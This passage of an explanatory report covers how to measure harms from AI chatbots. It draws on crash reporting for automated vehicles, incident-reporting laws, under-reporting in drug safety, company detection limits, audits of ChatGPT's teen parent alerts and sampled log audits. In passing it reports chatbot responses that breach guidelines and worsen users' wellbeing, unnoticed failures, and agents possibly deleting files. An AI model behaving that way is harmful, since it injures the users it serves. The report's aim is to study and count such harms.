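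OpenAI's count of poor responses includes any response that does not fully comply with its guidelines, and many of these may have had no effect on the user. Estimating injuries from this count would require knowing how often injuries follow poor responses and how often they follow good ones. If the rates were 40 and 30 per 100,000 conversations, about 1,600 injuries would follow the 4 million poor responses, but only 400 of them would be due to the responses. Neither rate is known, and a company's logs may not show what happened after the conversation ended.

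### Crashes of automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are much easier to study. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes. They must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved, for example, an airbag deployment, a specified level of property damage or a pedestrian being hit.

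Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly about damage to property. They estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

A crash is a physical event at a known time and place, so the company is very unlikely to miss it. The law requires the company to report the crash even if another driver was to blame, which avoids the problem of attribution. Miles driven are also a natural measure of exposure. With chatbots, someone has to find the conversation and judge the response before anything can be counted.

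Even in this case, the mileage is partly an estimate. An industry association publishes running totals, but the latest stopped in May 2025. To extend them, Mengesha and colleagues used milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and assumed that it drove about 58% of all automated miles, the average of its share of miles in the association's figures (49%) and its share of reported crashes (68%). Using 49% would lower the 2025 crash rate to about 4.4 per million miles, and using 68% would raise it to about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate probably did fall, though it is uncertain by how much.

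If Waymo's two shares describe the same period, it reported more than twice as many crashes per mile as the other companies combined. It may have driven in busier places or crashed more often, but it may also have reported minor crashes more completely.

Changes in reporting rules can also affect the trend. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of most crashes that caused only minor damage (under $1,000), which may explain part of the fall in the crash rate. Duplicate reports raise the count when two companies report the same crash or one company files an updated report.

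### What the law requires companies to report

Few AI harms are covered by a comparable duty. The table summarises the main laws as Mengesha and colleagues described them in May 2026. Frontier developers are companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents |
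| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, but not deployers | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |

The EU's duties take effect in stages. Reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, but nobody has to combine or publish them. The two American laws don't require publication either. Even if companies report everything these laws require, outside researchers might therefore get no data.

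Most of the harms discussed so far would not have to be reported under these laws. The American laws are limited to frontier developers and catastrophes, so they would not cover a small company whose app makes fake sexual images or a single cloned-voice fraud, and they would usually not cover bad advice from a chatbot. In Europe, a model that decides on loans can be a high-risk system, but a wrongly refused loan would also have to qualify as a serious incident. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

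*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems and requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government. Wei and Heim count this as compulsory incident reporting, while Mengesha and colleagues list no such duty outside the EU and the two American states. The disagreement may be over whether illegal content counts as an incident. Either way, a count of illegal content would be a poor measure of harm, because it depends on what the government prohibits.

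The EU also requires the providers of these systems and models to monitor them after release. This could eventually reveal more about common harms than reports of serious incidents do, because it involves collecting data even when nothing has gone badly wrong. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how companies should analyse the data, so results from different companies may not be comparable.

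### Cases that reporting systems miss

Medicine has had systems for reporting the side effects of drugs for decades, and they still miss most cases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). The studies compared official reports with the number of cases that researchers found or expected from other evidence. In the median study, 94% of cases had gone unreported, which implies a correction factor of about 17. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, or factors from about 6 to 50. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

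Reporting is far more complete for one kind of aviation incident. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the US aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, even though reporting is voluntary. The correction factor is therefore only 1.1.

The contrast suggests that a legal duty to report matters less than whether people recognise what happened. A bird strike often leaves visible evidence, and reporting one rarely means admitting a mistake. A doctor has to suspect that a drug caused a symptom that could have other causes, and may worry about being blamed. Harm from a chatbot is usually more like harm from a drug, so many cases would probably go unreported even if companies obeyed a law requiring them to report it.

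Having several sources also helps. At least ten other systems supplement the main reporting system for wildlife collisions. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. A similar system for chatbots would collect reports from users, relatives, doctors and the companies that build products on a model, then match them to remove duplicates.

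### What companies look for

Company records are complete only for the problems the company searches for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, material showing child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A count of self-harm and distress cases from that period would have been close to zero, however many users were affected.

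A company that searches for harms has to pay for the work, and the results may damage its reputation or become evidence in a lawsuit. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, after a study found troubling results about heavy users. Some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and nothing came of the idea for months. Their objection may have been reasonable, but a company with something to lose from bad news should not be the only judge of it.

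The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to check. If a company counts only the cases its staff have reviewed, the total will depend on how many reviewers it employs.

AI can review far more. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI models to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the failures the models found, so neither complaints nor a survey could have revealed them.

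But such a search can't estimate the total by itself. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules. Suppose the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The search would cover only 18% of violations. Sheahan also used only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with the most private problems may be more likely to refuse that permission.

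Better detection can make a product look more dangerous. Suppose a company has 1,000 harmful conversations in one year and finds 40% of them, then has 800 the next year and finds 75%. Its count rises from 400 to 600, although harm fell by a fifth. Detection rates are likely to change, since Sheahan found that newer models were better at spotting failures than older ones. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that its system for blocking content sometimes underestimates how serious a message is, and that the company is adjusting the thresholds.

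Companies could correct for this by keeping a secure sample of old conversations and running each new detector on it. If the new detector finds 50% more cases than the old one in the same conversations, a 50% rise in the published count may be due entirely to the change of detector. This is the same idea as giving half of a survey's respondents the old wording of a question.

The purpose of a reporting system affects what companies will disclose. Wei and Heim explain that systems for learning and systems for holding companies responsible often need opposite rules, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes both compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a separate, voluntary database of anonymised reports. Together they would probably produce more information than either alone, but researchers could not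 use the voluntary reports to measure how common a harm is.

### Audits with planted conversations

Outsiders can test a company's detector by pretending to be users. Because they write the conversations themselves, they know which ones the detector should catch. This is an advantage over follow-ups of documented abuse, which cover only cases that somebody discovered.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used this approach in October 2026 to test the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts across 450 prompts.

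OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after parents link an account, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. According to 凤凰网, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, but that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If OpenAI is right, the tests measured a gap in the first few hours rather than the system's normal performance.

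Two alerts out of 450 prompts also can't be read as a 0.4% detection rate, because not every prompt should necessarily trigger an alert and prompts from the same account are not independent tests. If 13 accounts had each been a fair test and none had produced an alert, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 25%. A better audit would use several hundred accounts, link them days in advance and specify beforehand which conversations should lead to an alert. It would still overstate sensitivity if real teenagers express themselves less clearly than testers do.

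### Measuring the reporting rate from logs

An audit of real conversations could measure the share of cases that neither the victim nor the company has noticed, which no abuse survey can do. Harmful conversations are rare, so a simple random sample would contain very few. Auditors can find more by sampling most heavily where they expect cases.

Suppose a company has 100 million conversations in a month. Its normal detector flags 100,000. A second, much more sensitive detector picks out another 2 million that might be harmful. Trained reviewers then read a random sample from each group.

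| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the normal detector | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Flagged only by the sensitive detector | 2,000,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Not flagged | 97,900,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

An estimated 80,000 conversations were harmful, and the normal detector found 62.5% of them. If users had complained about 320 of the 80,000, the reporting rate would be 0.4% and the correction factor 250. The unflagged conversations could still include about 15,000 more harmful ones, even though a sample of 20,000 contained none, and that would raise the factor to nearly 300. The remaining uncertainty is small compared with that in the fraud estimates.

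Auditors could calculate separate factors for men and women or for different ages if they sampled enough cases from each group. Companies often don't know a user's sex, so auditors might have to ask a sample of users, and get their permission to link the answers to their conversations. Auditors could also ask these users what happened after the conversations, which would help to distinguish poor responses from injuries.

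Reviewers will sometimes disagree about which conversations are harmful. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases. At least two people should review each conversation, and auditors should publish how much the estimate changes when they count only the cases on which all reviewers agree.

The audit would involve strangers reading very private conversations, so it would need strict safeguards. An independent body should choose the sample, because a company could leave out its worst failures. Software could remove names and other identifying details before reviewers saw the text. Reviewers could work on a secure system that lets them export only totals, and auditors should not publish totals for groups with very few cases. Users should know that such audits take place. If they can opt out, auditors should report how many do, because those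 users may differ from the rest. The auditors would also need a plan for conversations that show someone is in immediate danger.

The text of a conversation is not enough to investigate incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases or changing files. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Public incident databases rarely contain this information. Without it, an auditor might see that a user's files had disappeared but not whether the agent, the user or another program had deleted them.

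Log audits can cover only systems whose operators keep logs. People can download some AI models and run them on their own computers, and someone who uses one to make a fake sexual image leaves no record with the company that built the model. Estimating harms like these still requires the population surveys described earlier.
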